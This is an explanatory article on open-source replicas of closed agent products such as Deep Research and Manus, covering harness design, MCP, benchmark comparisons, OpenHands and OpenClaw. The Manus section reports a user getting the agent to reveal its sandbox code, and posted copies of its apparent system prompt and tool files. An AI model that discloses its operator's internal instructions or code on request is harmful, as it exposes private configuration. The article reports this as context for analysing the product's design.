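# Open-source replication of closed AI agent products and public access to agentic AI

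## What is an agent product made of, and what counts as replicating one?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task in several steps, using a language model to choose each step. The model is a trained neural network that reads text or images and produces an output. Ordinary software around the model acts on that output, for example by running a search, opening a file or sending an email, and then feeds the result back to the model. Companies sell agents that research a question, repair software or manage a person's calendar.

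Many of these products are closed, meaning the company keeps the code and model private and customers use them on its terms. Examples include OpenAI's Deep Research, which browses the web and writes reports, and Manus, which runs multi-step jobs from research to data analysis. Within hours or weeks of such a launch, outside developers often release their own free version, or replica, based on what they know of the product's functions. The term "replica" covers very different achievements, because a product has several parts and outsiders can reproduce some far more easily than others.

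### One request through the agent loop

Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, is a good example because OpenAI publishes its code. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows one request through it. A user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project to readers.

Codex adds a lot of text to that sentence before the model receives it. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of tools and their required inputs, a description of which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Codex sends all this to a server that runs the model. The model returns some reasoning and a tool call, which is a structured request for an action, here to run a command that prints the contents of README.md.

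Because the model cannot open the file itself, Codex runs the command on the user's machine, appends the file's text to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The next output may contain another tool call, such as one that edits the file, which Codex handles the same way. The loop stops when the output contains no tool call, only a message to the user, which in Bolin's example is that the diagram is in place. If the user replies that something is missing from the diagram, a new turn begins with the entire history in the prompt.

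Codex resends the history with every request because the server handles each one independently. A task with hundreds of tool calls can therefore outgrow the context window, the most text a model can handle in one call. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues the task.

### Model, harness and hosted service

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It comprises the instructions, the tools, the memory and the code that runs the loop. An agent framework is reusable code from which developers build harnesses. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H the harness, and they split H into six components:

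- an observation interface, which determines what reaches the model from outside;
- a context manager, which assembles and shortens the prompt;
- a control loop, which decides whether to continue or stop;
- an action interface, which executes tool calls;
- a store for the state of the task and the files it produces;
- a layer for verification and governance, which checks results and enforces permissions.

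A commercial product adds a hosted service to this pair: the servers, the connections to customers' accounts, payment and support.

Outsiders have a different kind of access to each layer. They can use a closed model only through the provider's API, the paid interface that lets programs send requests to the model. They can study the responses, but some of the output stays hidden. For example, Codex receives a readable summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. Any harness can send the encrypted text back on the next call, but its developers cannot read it.

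The harness is sometimes public, as with Codex. When it isn't, developers infer it from the product's behaviour and whatever the company has published. Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes OpenAI's product as a language model plus an internal framework that OpenAI had disclosed little about. That was enough to begin a replication, since any agent that answers questions from the web needs a search tool, a way to read pages and files, and a loop. This kind of inference recovers what a harness does, but not its exact instructions or the many small corrections engineers make after watching an agent fail.

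Outsiders can write their own version of much of the hosted service, as the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger did with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A personal agent connects to one person's accounts, files and messages and can act for that person continuously. *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* (FitzGerald, 2026) explains that a program called the Gateway runs on the user's own device, stores the user's memory and preferences there, and manages the connections to email and calendar. The user can switch the model from Claude to ChatGPT or DeepSeek with a one-line command and keep everything else. However, users take on security work that a single company would otherwise do.

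Access to other companies' platforms is harder to reproduce, because it depends on their permission. For example, Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, regardless of the quality of their code, until the Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures.

### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting to outside tools used to be a large part of building a harness, since each service needed its own adapter. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is an open standard for these connections. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port.

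The owner of a data source or service runs a small program, called an MCP server, that lists its tools in a fixed format. Bolin's example is a weather server with a forecast tool that requires a latitude and a longitude. The harness copies the tool's name, description and required inputs into the prompt. When the model calls the tool, the harness passes the call to the server and returns the result to the model, as it does with any other tool. Codex runs its own commands in a restricted environment called a sandbox, but it does not confine these outside tools there, so each server has to enforce its own limits.

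By December 2025, more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol. Anthropic then donated the protocol to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared open-source projects. Because the protocol is shared, a replica can often use a connector written for a closed product without changing it.

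Companies still compete on the service around the protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a directory of over 950 connectors and a sign-in system that lets an administrator authorise a connector once for a whole organisation. A replica's developers would have to build and staff their own equivalents.

### Open-source code, open weights and API access

Software is open-source when its developers publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. A model is open-weight when anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers set during training, even if the developer does not release the training data or code. With API access, the provider runs the model on its own servers and charges for each request, and the customer receives neither the source code nor the parameters.

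An agent can combine these in any way, so the label "open-source agent" doesn't specify whether the model is open. Codex CLI has an open harness and calls a closed OpenAI model by default, though users can point it at any server that implements the same interface. MiroFlow, an open-source framework for research agents, works with the closed models GPT and Claude and with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The *MiroFlow* paper (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy reliance on costly commercial APIs among the main weaknesses of existing agent frameworks. Someone who downloads an agent that relies on such an API has a working harness but depends on the model's provider. If the provider raises its price, retires the model or closes the account, the agent stops until its user finds another model.

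### Two benchmarks: GAIA and SWE-bench Verified

To show that a replica performs as well as the original, developers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For research agents, they usually choose *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), which contains 466 questions that are simple to understand but tedious to answer, each with one short correct answer.

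One of the hard questions, which Hugging Face uses as its example, asks which fruits in the 2008 painting "Embroidery from Uzbekistan" also appeared on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. The question identifies the ship only as the one later used as a floating prop in the film *The Last Voyage*. An agent has to recognise the fruits in the painting, identify the ship, find the menu and compare the two lists. It must then give the fruits in the plural, in clockwise order from the top of the painting. A program compares the answer with the stored one and allows only small differences in format, so a single wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

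In 2023, people answered 92% of GAIA's questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The benchmark now does little to distinguish strong agents from one another. The official leaderboard's section for questions with public answers has been closed as no longer informative, and a system dated June 2026 scores 93.36% on the questions with withheld answers. Mialon and colleagues also left out tasks that require uploading a file, posting a comment or booking a meeting, because they did not want agents to spam real websites. A high score is therefore weak evidence about a personal agent, which mainly acts through accounts.

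Coding agents have commonly been tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real open-source Python projects. In one task, Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, accepts new usernames that end in an invisible line break. Its username check uses a text pattern ending in a symbol that, in Python, also matches just before a final line break. The repair replaces that symbol with one that matches only at the very end. For each task, the agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the repair. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the agent's fix succeeds if the hidden tests that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still pass.

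OpenAI built the set by having 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the older SWE-bench, with three people checking each one, but some faulty tasks remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had flaws that caused correct repairs to be rejected or made the task nearly impossible. Some of the answers had also appeared in models' training data. Given only the identifier of the Django task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new pattern and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation after another audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, led it to estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench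 Pro's tasks were also broken.

### Four things that developers call replication

The most modest claim of replication is that a system copies the original's functions, meaning it takes the same kind of request and returns the same kind of result, such as a report with sources. To support this claim, developers need to list what the original does and test both systems on ordinary tasks, reporting the failures as well. A demonstration video proves only that the function worked once. Gaps in function can be clear from the start. Hugging Face's first replica of Deep Research read web pages only as text, and its developers wrote that full parity would require a more capable browser.

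Benchmark scores are easy to compare wrongly, even though matching one sounds like a stricter test of replication. Both agents must face the same questions under the same scoring rules with the same number of attempts. Developers also need to rerun the same model in the same harness on the same tasks, because results vary by chance. Su and colleagues trace this variation to random sampling in the model, failed tool calls and changing search results. Scores are also less certain when a benchmark has few questions. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time, tested once on GAIA's 165 public questions, has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 165), or about 3.8 percentage points, so a five-point lead over another agent could easily be luck. GAIA's official leaderboard makes comparison harder still by listing only each system's best run.

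Even a solid match does not show which layer produced it. *GAIA Benchmark*, a leaderboard that Princeton's HAL team maintains, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 64.24% in one harness and 35.76% in another, with the same high reasoning setting and one run each. In 2024, GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on an easier version of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. For this reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench compare language models separately from the main board for whole systems. A replica with a newer model can therefore equal the original's published score even if its harness is worse. To test the harness, developers have to use the same model in the replica and the original.

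Rewriting the code is a narrower task that reproduces the harness of a particular program, such as Anthropic's closed coding agent Claude Code. In a clean-room rewrite, people who have never seen the source write new code from a description of what the program does. The technical evidence that a rewrite matches the original is a set of tests in which both programs receive identical inputs and model outputs, then run the same commands and leave the same files behind. A claim of clean-room work also needs documents showing who wrote the description, who wrote the code, and what each of them had seen. A successful rewrite can still send every request to the original company's model.

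Rebuilding the whole system with an open-weight model removes that dependence, but only if no closed model is still used for supporting tasks such as reading images or checking answers. For example, the June 2026 entry on GAIA's leaderboard combines two open-weight models, from Nvidia and Alibaba, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so nobody could run it without two closed providers. Convincing evidence would be a full list of the models with their versions, downloadable weights for each, and a benchmark run with access to commercial model APIs switched off.

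The original company may also have trained its model for the agent's job. *Agents Go Deep*, a news item on Deep Research, notes that Hugging Face's attempt to replicate it did not include this training. Guo and colleagues write that developers increasingly train the model itself to plan, use tools and recover from errors. As these abilities move from the harness into the model, copying only the harness reproduces less of the product.

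## How can a closed agent be rebuilt in hours or days?

In early 2025, two groups of outside developers copied closed agents by building a harness and calling an existing model through an API. Neither group trained a model for its first version. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes open-source AI software, copied OpenAI's Deep Research in a little over a day. Five developers from MetaGPT, an open-source framework for teams of cooperating agents, had a first copy of Manus running in three hours.

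### What OpenAI disclosed about Deep Research

OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2 February 2025), described the product's behaviour in detail but contained no code and none of the instructions that the harness gives the model. A user types a question, attaches files if necessary, and receives a report with citations after 5 to 30 minutes. A sidebar shows the agent's steps and sources while it works.

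OpenAI also published long extracts from such runs. In one, the agent looks for a nano-compound in a 2012 article from the journal *Scientific Reports*. Short summaries of the model's reasoning alternate with labels that mark a web search or a visit to a page. When a page seems unavailable, the agent considers looking for a stored copy or trying different search terms. Besides its search and reading tools, the agent has one for running Python code, according to the announcement.

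Two other disclosures were less useful for a quick rebuild. Deep Research ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released, so outsiders could not use it. OpenAI had also trained the model for this job by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Outsiders could not repeat that training in a day.

This type of product was already familiar. Jannik (2025), in *The Agent Deep Dive*, credits Google with the first deep research product and OpenAI with popularizing the idea. Jannik's article examines another open replica, by the developer David Zhang. Hugging Face noted that several more had appeared while its own team worked. TechCrunch, quoted in the Hacker News thread *Open Deep Research* (2025), noted that all these copies lacked o3.

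### The parts Hugging Face reused

Hugging Face published its replica, Open Deep Research, on 4 February. The team already had smolagents, its own library for building agents. It took a web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, an open-source agent from Microsoft Research, and changed them only slightly. The browser was text-only, so the agent could not look at a chart or click through a site as a person would. The team used OpenAI's o1 as the model, according to *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a technical report on a later open-source agent from the Chinese company Jingdong.

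The main design decision, to have the agent express its actions as computer code, also came from published work. Wang and colleagues proposed this approach in 2024, and smolagents follows it.

### Twenty JSON calls or one program

Many harnesses require the model to write each action in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data, such as a tool's name or the search terms. The harness usually runs one action per call to the model. With smolagents, the model can instead write a short Python program that calls the tools as functions, and the harness runs the whole program before calling the model again.

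Hugging Face explains the difference with four parallel streams of five consecutive actions. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has to check the old breakfast menus of four ships. It could write:

```python
for ship in ships:                           # four streams
    results = search(ship + " menu 1949")    # action 1
    page = open_page(results[0])             # action 2
    text = read_text(page)                   # action 3
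    fruits = find_fruits(text)               # action 4
    save(ship, fruits)                       # action 5
```

By Hugging Face's count, the model would need twenty steps to write the twenty calls in JSON, while the program takes one step. The difference in how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) the model reads is even larger, because a harness like Codex resends the history at each step. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *t* more, the model reads 20*p* + 190*t* tokens to request all twenty actions in JSON and *p* tokens to write the program.

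Reducing twenty steps to one is a best case, however. The program fixes all five actions in advance, which works only when the model can choose each action without reading the previous result. An interface that accepted several JSON calls at once would also reduce the twenty steps to five, because the four streams are independent. Hugging Face cites a much smaller average saving from Wang and colleagues, about 30% fewer steps.

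Code also lets an agent store an image in a variable and use it again four steps later, whereas a JSON agent has to name the image and keep track of it in text. An agent that writes code can use existing software libraries as tools, and models are trained on a great deal of code.

Open Deep Research scored 55.15% on GAIA's validation set, the 165 questions with public answers. When the team switched the same set-up from code to JSON, it scored 33%, a loss of about 36 questions. The drop is too large to be luck, but the test compared two modes of one library that Hugging Face had designed around code, so it doesn't show that every agent using JSON is that much weaker.

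### How close the copy came

GAIA has three levels of difficulty, and its validation set has 53 questions at level 1, 86 at level 2 and 26 at level 3, according to *Agent KB* (2025). The scores below are percentages of correct answers. The figures for Deep Research and the earlier record come from OpenAI, and the replica's scores by level come from *JoyAgent-JDGenie*. Hugging Face rounded the score of Magentic-One, the best earlier open framework, to 46%, so the exact figure here is from *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025).

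| System | All | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 67.36 | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.6 |
| Best earlier result listed by OpenAI | 63.64 | 67.92 | 67.44 | 42.31 |
| Open Deep Research | 55.15 | 67.9 | 53.5 | 34.6 |
| Magentic-One | 46.06 | – | – | – |
| Open Deep Research with JSON | 33 | – | – | – |

The replica answered 91 questions correctly, about 20 fewer than Deep Research. It trailed by 6 points on the easier level 1 questions and by 16 on level 2. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain the overall gap of 12 points. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) reports standard deviations of 1.9 and 3.5 points in the overall GAIA scores of two small trained models, each run eight times.

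The two scores still do not come from identical tests. OpenAI's scores for each level do not correspond to whole numbers of questions (74.29% of 53 questions is 39.4), so they are probably averages over repeated runs. OpenAI also found that GAIA's answers had leaked widely online, and blocked several websites during its evaluation. An agent that searches the web without such a block might find an answer it was supposed to work out.

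The scores for the earlier record in the table match those that *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists for h2oGPTe, a closed agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5. A harness around a model that anyone could rent had therefore come within four points of Deep Research before Deep Research existed.

Some press coverage exaggerated the result. The Tom's Guide article *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica* reported that the copy had already matched the original's benchmark performance, but Hugging Face had written that a full open reproduction would take time.

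### Why a later table has 49.7%

A year later, Su and colleagues listed smolagents with o1 at 49.7% in their comparison of agent frameworks. This appears to be a separate entry from Hugging Face's 55.15%, not a failed attempt to repeat that result. Smolagents is a general library, while Open Deep Research is one application of it with its own tools. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* lists them in separate rows, with Open Deep Research at 55.2% and smolagents at 49.7%, both using o1. It copied the two figures from *OAgents*, by Zhu, Qin and colleagues, because rerunning the systems would have taken too much computing power.

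The scores correspond to 91 and 82 correct answers. Each system answered 46 level 2 questions correctly, but the application answered seven more at level 1 and two more at level 3. Since the systems use the same model and differ mostly on the easiest questions, the cause may be mundane, such as a failed tool or an answer in the wrong format. Neither comparison includes enough detail about the set-ups to identify the cause.

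Details of this kind can move a score by five points. In the Jingdong team's tests, switching the search engine from Google to Bing lowered their agent's score from 75.2% to 58.8%. When Su and colleagues added a final step in which a second model rewrote the answer in the format GAIA requires, their average rose from 59.6% to 73.9%. Chance could also explain the whole gap. If each score came from a single run with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 3.5 × √2, or about 4.9 points.

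Rerunning published code does not always reproduce the published score. *Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) reports a test of OWL, another open framework, with its default settings and some of the same paid tools. The score was lower than the one OWL's developers had reported. *Autogenesis* (2026) warns that its GAIA table is not a controlled comparison, and one entry in it counts the best of three attempts.

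*From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) lists Hugging Face's deep research agent at 54.88% with GPT-4o and 59.39% with GPT-4.1, results more favorable to the company's original figure.

### What users learned about Manus

The Chinese start-up Monica introduced Manus in early March 2025 as an invitation-only preview. Its website showed the agent working through whole tasks, such as planning a trip or building an online dashboard about Tesla's shares. Monica also said Manus had beaten Deep Research on GAIA. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), the company had revealed too little for outsiders to check this claim.

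A user soon asked Manus for the code running in its sandbox, and the agent supplied it. He concluded from the code that Manus used Claude Sonnet, 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model control a web browser. Yichao Ji, Monica's chief scientist, confirmed the basic architecture and said the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Monica had trained further. He also said that Manus would not exist without open-source software.

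The GitHub user jlia0 posted what appear to be Manus's tool files and its system prompt, the general instructions that a harness sends ahead of the user's request. They describe an ordinary agent loop that makes one tool call at a time. A separate planner supplies numbered steps, which the agent copies into a checklist file named todo.md and ticks off, so that it can find its place if older events drop out of the prompt.

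Many of the rules look like fixes for failures the engineers had seen. For example, the agent must open the original page rather than rely on the summary in the search results. It must run commands in a mode that skips confirmation requests, because these could leave it waiting for a reply. For a long document, it must save each section as a separate draft and then join the drafts without shortening them. Such fixes are hard to infer from a demonstration, but anyone with the leaked prompt can read them in plain language.

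Ji warned that attempts to make Manus reveal its prompts usually produced invented text. He explained that the agent users talk to has no access to the internals of the planner or the other components. The posted files are consistent with this, since they describe the form in which a plan arrives but contain no instructions for the planner. They therefore plausibly describe one component, though Ji did not vouch for the wording. Even without knowing whether a rule is authentic, developers can test whether adding it to an agent improves the results.

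The JSON result may not apply to all agents. The files show that Manus made one structured tool call per step, the pattern that had lowered the score of Hugging Face's agent by 22 points, yet Su and colleagues list Manus at 73.3% on GAIA. The two agents used different models, and the Manus score had not been independently checked when Monica announced it. Still, the score suggests that the penalty depended on the rest of Hugging Face's set-up.

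Developers can study many other products in this way. The public collection *system prompts and models of ai tools* includes texts attributed to the closed coding products Cursor, Replit and v0. A separate folder holds the prompts of open-source agents, including Codex CLI.

### OpenManus in three hours

Liang, Xiang and colleagues write in *OpenManus* that they finished their prototype within three hours, and they describe it as a simple implementation. The user installs it, adds a model provider's API key to a settings file and types a request. The example settings name OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the copy did not use the same family of models as the original.

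The developers credit five projects. They thank two for basic support: Anthropic's sample code that lets a model operate a computer, and Browser Use, the browser software that users had found in Manus. The other three are AAAJ (Agent-as-a-Judge), which uses agents to evaluate other agents, MetaGPT, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The developers do not credit the posted Manus files or say how they learned about the design, but the public examples of Manus at work would have been enough for a rough copy.

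OpenManus was released without a comparison with Manus. An early version of the project's README, MetaGPT's *OpenManus*, lists standardised evaluation on GAIA and a second benchmark, TAU-Bench, among its future plans. A still earlier version, also titled *OpenManus*, has "Comprehensive Benchmarks" on its roadmap. The later README has a demonstration video but no scores. The large GAIA tables by Su and colleagues and the Jingdong team also omit OpenManus.

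OpenManus is claimed to perform the same kinds of task as Manus. The evidence for Open Deep Research is much stronger, because Hugging Face tested it on the benchmark OpenAI had used and published how far it scored below OpenAI's product.

### The general procedure

Both replicas began with a list of functions. Developers can compile one from demonstrations, help pages and their own use of the product. They can leave out whatever would take too long to build, as Hugging Face did with visual browsing. The functions they choose to include largely determine how long a first version takes.

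The next task is to infer a design that could produce those functions, even if it differs from the original. Hugging Face had no evidence that Deep Research expressed its actions as code, but chose that method because earlier research recommended it.

Agents can now help with this task. renschni asked OpenAI's Deep Research how to rebuild Manus from open-source components and published the result in *Manus Autonomous AI Agent*. The plan names a component for each function, including Docker for the sandbox and Playwright for controlling the browser. The plan is weak evidence about how Manus works. For example, it says the agent acts through Python programs, but the instructions posted by jlia0 require a structured tool call at every step, and running code is only one of the tools.

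Most of the speed comes from the third task, which is joining parts that already exist. Closed products often use the same parts. Manus rents its virtual computers from E2B, a company that starts a small isolated machine for each session and can keep it running for hours. Su and colleagues also use E2B in MiroFlow. Both the original company and its imitators can therefore use a service that would have taken months to build. Libraries such as smolagents make the assembly easy enough for beginners. The online lesson *Build a deep research agent* starts with a search tool and a tool for opening web pages, then has the agent find the ten most visited museums and the temperatures there.

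Finally, the developers test the copy on a public benchmark, preferably the one in the original company's announcement. Developers working quickly can easily skip this step, as OpenManus's did. Even a good score may be misleading. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) warns that a model may have seen GAIA's questions or answers during training, since both were public before the training ended. Testing also helps developers compare designs. Hugging Face learned how much its code-writing agent mattered only by running the JSON version on the same questions.

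### Errors in the Open Deep Research demo

Hugging Face put a live demonstration of its replica online, and some users reported problems below the announcement. One had waited several times in queues of more than 100 users, then got an error because the agent had sent the model 419,624 tokens, well over its limit of 128,000. Another waited about an hour for each attempt and got the same error, with 709,582 tokens. The harness, unlike Codex, had not shortened the text the agent gathered in time to keep it within the model's limit.

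People who tried to run the program on their own computers also had trouble. Two reported errors after installing the required software, and another asked for instructions. Gulati (2025) had difficulties too, and then wrote out the installation steps in *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*. A later README, Hugging Face's *Open Deep Research*, also includes installation steps. At one point the demonstration stopped working.

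These problems are consistent with the score of 55%, because a benchmark run can count a crash as one wrong answer among 165, while the same crash leaves a user who has queued for an hour with nothing. Aymeric, a smolagents maintainer who worked on the replica, told Hacker News readers that it was "not a production app" and would need to be faster and easier to use.

The original products had similar problems. Fortune (2025) reported complaints that Manus was slow, made factual mistakes and sometimes crashed before finishing. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, tried it and called it half-finished. Monica's Zhang Tao acknowledged that the company had designed its servers only for demonstrations. OpenAI warned that Deep Research could invent facts, confuse rumours with authoritative sources and fail to convey its uncertainty.

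Agents are hard to make dependable partly because their tasks are long. A typical Manus task takes about 50 tool calls, according to *Manus Context Engineering*, the Manus team's later summary of lessons. If each call succeeded 99% of the time and any failure ruined the task, only 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of tasks would succeed. At 99.9% per call, about 95% would. Real agents can recover from some errors, so this is only an illustration, but it explains why so much engineering goes into recovery.

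MiroFlow's harness retries a failed call a limited number of times, then switches to a substitute tool, and finally gives the model a short description of what went wrong. When Su and colleagues removed the retries, the average GAIA score fell only from 71.9% to 69.0%. Benchmark scores can therefore miss much of what separates a prototype from a reliable product.

Keeping costs down also takes continuing work. Manus reads about 100 tokens for every token it writes. Claude Sonnet cost $3.00 per million tokens for new input, but $0.30 for input the provider had recently processed and stored. The lower price applies only to an unchanged beginning of the prompt, so the engineers have to keep the opening of each prompt stable. They rebuilt the framework four times as they found better ways to manage the prompt.

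The product a replica imitates keeps changing. Hugging Face copied Deep Research as it was on 2 February 2025. OpenAI gave users access to a visual browser in July 2025 and added connections to outside services through MCP in February 2026.

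## How do open-source frameworks spread agent capabilities?

An open-source replica soon falls behind the product it imitates, but its code can stay useful for much longer because other developers can reuse parts of it to build different agents. Large companies also adopt ideas from open-source projects in their products, and developers then make new open-source copies of those products. OpenHands, OpenClaw and Meta's Muse are three well-documented cases.

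### From a copy of Devin to OpenHands

In March 2024, the start-up Cognition showed Devin, a closed coding agent it presented as the first AI software engineer. Outside developers started an open-source copy called OpenDevin, later renamed OpenHands. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *OpenHands* that Devin first inspired them, but write that outside contributions quickly took the project beyond software engineering.

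By then, more than 188 people had made over 2,100 contributions. The paper's authors worked at universities in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Australia and Vietnam, at companies including Alibaba, and at All Hands AI, which develops OpenHands. Xingyao Wang, the lead author, had also proposed the method that Hugging Face's smolagents uses, in which agents act by writing code.

OpenHands lets an agent write code, run commands and look things up on the web, as a human programmer does. It keeps one chronological record of everything that happens, called the event stream. In the agent loop, which resembles that of Codex, a function called `step` builds the prompt from the event stream and converts the model's reply into an action, such as a shell command, Python code or a browser click.

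The agent's actions run inside a container, an isolated environment that the program Docker creates for each session. A small server in the container receives each action and passes it to a command line, a Python session or a Chromium browser. The user chooses the one folder on their machine that the container shares, so a mistaken command should do no damage outside that folder. Users can also supply their own container, with the operating system and software their project needs.

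A developer who wants a different agent mainly has to write a new `step` function, because OpenHands already provides the sandbox, the browser, the record and the user interface. The simplified example in the paper takes about 25 lines, many of which sort the model's replies into types of action. This division of labour is probably the main reason a copy of one product could become the basis for many others. At the time of the paper, OpenHands included more than ten agents, and its general agent could hand a browsing task to a specialised one.

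Wang and colleagues keep the shared toolbox small by adding a tool only if a model could not easily write the code itself, or if the job needs a second model, such as one that transcribes speech. A tool for opening spreadsheet files doesn't qualify, because models can already write code that uses the standard Python library for it. The same agent can therefore do more as models improve, without anyone writing new tools.

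The platform also includes 15 benchmarks, so researchers can test a new agent without building their own test setup. Wang and colleagues compare twelve agent frameworks and list OpenHands as the only one with every feature they considered, from a built-in browser to an evaluation system. They chose the features, so the comparison mostly shows what they set out to build.

### OpenHands on SWE-bench, and its role since

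Wang and colleagues tested the general agent on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that costs less to run. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 26.0% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.10 each. Three other open-source agents did slightly better: Aider (26.3%), Moatless Tools (26.7%) and Agentless (27.3%).

Those three were built for software work, while the OpenHands agent used the same general instructions for other kinds of tasks. It correctly answered 52.0% of the questions on a graduate-level science test. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, it completed 15.3%, compared with 20.2% for the best system in the comparison.

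On 1 November, Neubig and Wang (2024), in *OpenHands CodeAct 2.1*, reported solving 41.7% of SWE-bench Lite (125 tasks, up from 78) and 53% of SWE-bench Verified. They had switched to a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed problems with how the agent moved between folders, and adopted function calling (structured tool calls like those in Codex). Because they made all these changes together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from improvements to the harness.

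The change to function calling also complicates Hugging Face's comparison of code with JSON, because an agent can evidently combine the two. The new OpenHands agent still ran Python and shell commands, but it placed them inside structured requests.

These scores are now dated, and SWE-bench Verified has since lost most of its value as a test of leading agents. OpenHands's role is clearer than its rank among coding agents in 2026. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes it as a platform for building and evaluating agents, including for data analysis and personal automation. The project's website presents it as a foundation for coding agents that can use any model, and offers a development kit for building on it. OpenHands began as a copy of Devin, and the developers of OpenManus, a copy of Manus, also credited it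 with helping their project.

### OpenClaw's first year

OpenClaw began as an independent project rather than a copy of a particular closed product. Peter Steinberger published its first code on 25 November 2025, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). The project was then called Clawdbot. In a retrospective from November 2026, a writer for the Spanish technology site Xataka recalls struggling with the command line to install and configure it.

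Once it was running, people gave it instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram, which they already knew how to use. It worked on most devices, even an old Android phone. Many users chose a Mac mini, a small Apple desktop computer, and the versions with the most memory sold out.

Companies already sold agents with abilities similar to OpenClaw's, including Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. Xataka's writer thinks OpenClaw succeeded because it was free and open-source and people could run it themselves. They can run it themselves because the Gateway is a program on the user's own device.

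In FitzGerald's example of booking a restaurant, the Gateway might look up the user's free evenings and dietary preferences, then pass them to whichever model the user has chosen. The Gateway stores memories and activity logs as files that a person can read, edit or delete. Users can rotate between model providers so that no single company receives a complete record of what they do. For sensitive tasks, they can run a small open-weight model on their own machine. Protection is only partial with a cloud model, because the provider still receives everything the Gateway puts in the prompt.

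By 15 February 2026, less than three months after OpenClaw's first code appeared, 600 contributors had made 10,000 commits (saved changes to the code). On the same day, Willison reported that Steinberger was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to a new independent foundation. Xataka confirms that the foundation took it over.

Development continued after Steinberger's move. Version 2.0, which InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) covered in September, changed installation, the browser interface, memory, security features and the handling of skills, which are add-on packages of instructions or code that give the agent new abilities.

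### Which companies built on OpenClaw, and which imitated it

Businesses began to promote themselves using OpenClaw's popularity before they had much to offer. Kris Marszalek, who had paid $70 million for the domain ai.com, advertised his service during the Super Bowl and called it the first secure and easy-to-use implementation of OpenClaw. When Willison looked, visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

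Other companies soon released working products. FitzGerald writes that OpenClaw prompted nearly every major Chinese technology company to launch an equivalent, such as Xiaomi's Miclaw, Moonshot AI's Kimi Claw and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw. The names make OpenClaw's influence hard to doubt, but they don't show whether the companies used its code or wrote their own.

Some companies reused the code itself. Xataka reports that Xiaomi built MiMo Claw directly on OpenClaw, as the South Korean electronics company LG did with ThinQ Claw. Nvidia's NemoClaw is also built on OpenClaw's framework, according to FitzGerald. Nvidia added security and privacy tools and published the result as open-source software. NemoClaw uses Nvidia's own Nemotron models unless the user selects another, which suggests that one reason for a company to give away a harness is to bring users to its models.

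In March 2026, people in Shenzhen queued to have OpenClaw installed. Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba offered ready-made cloud versions for Chinese services such as WeChat, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Rallies As Muse AI Tops App Charts*. These versions spared users the installation but moved the agent off their own machines. As a result, OpenClaw's abilities reached more people than the local storage that had distinguished it.

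Xataka counts Perplexity's Personal Computer and Google's Gemini Spark among the products that imitated Steinberger's work. It also mentions OpenAI's Dots, persistent agents that run on the company's servers. The evidence of borrowing is weaker for these products than for those built on OpenClaw's code, because always-on agents were an obvious next step for companies that already had capable models, and they could have developed similar functions independently.

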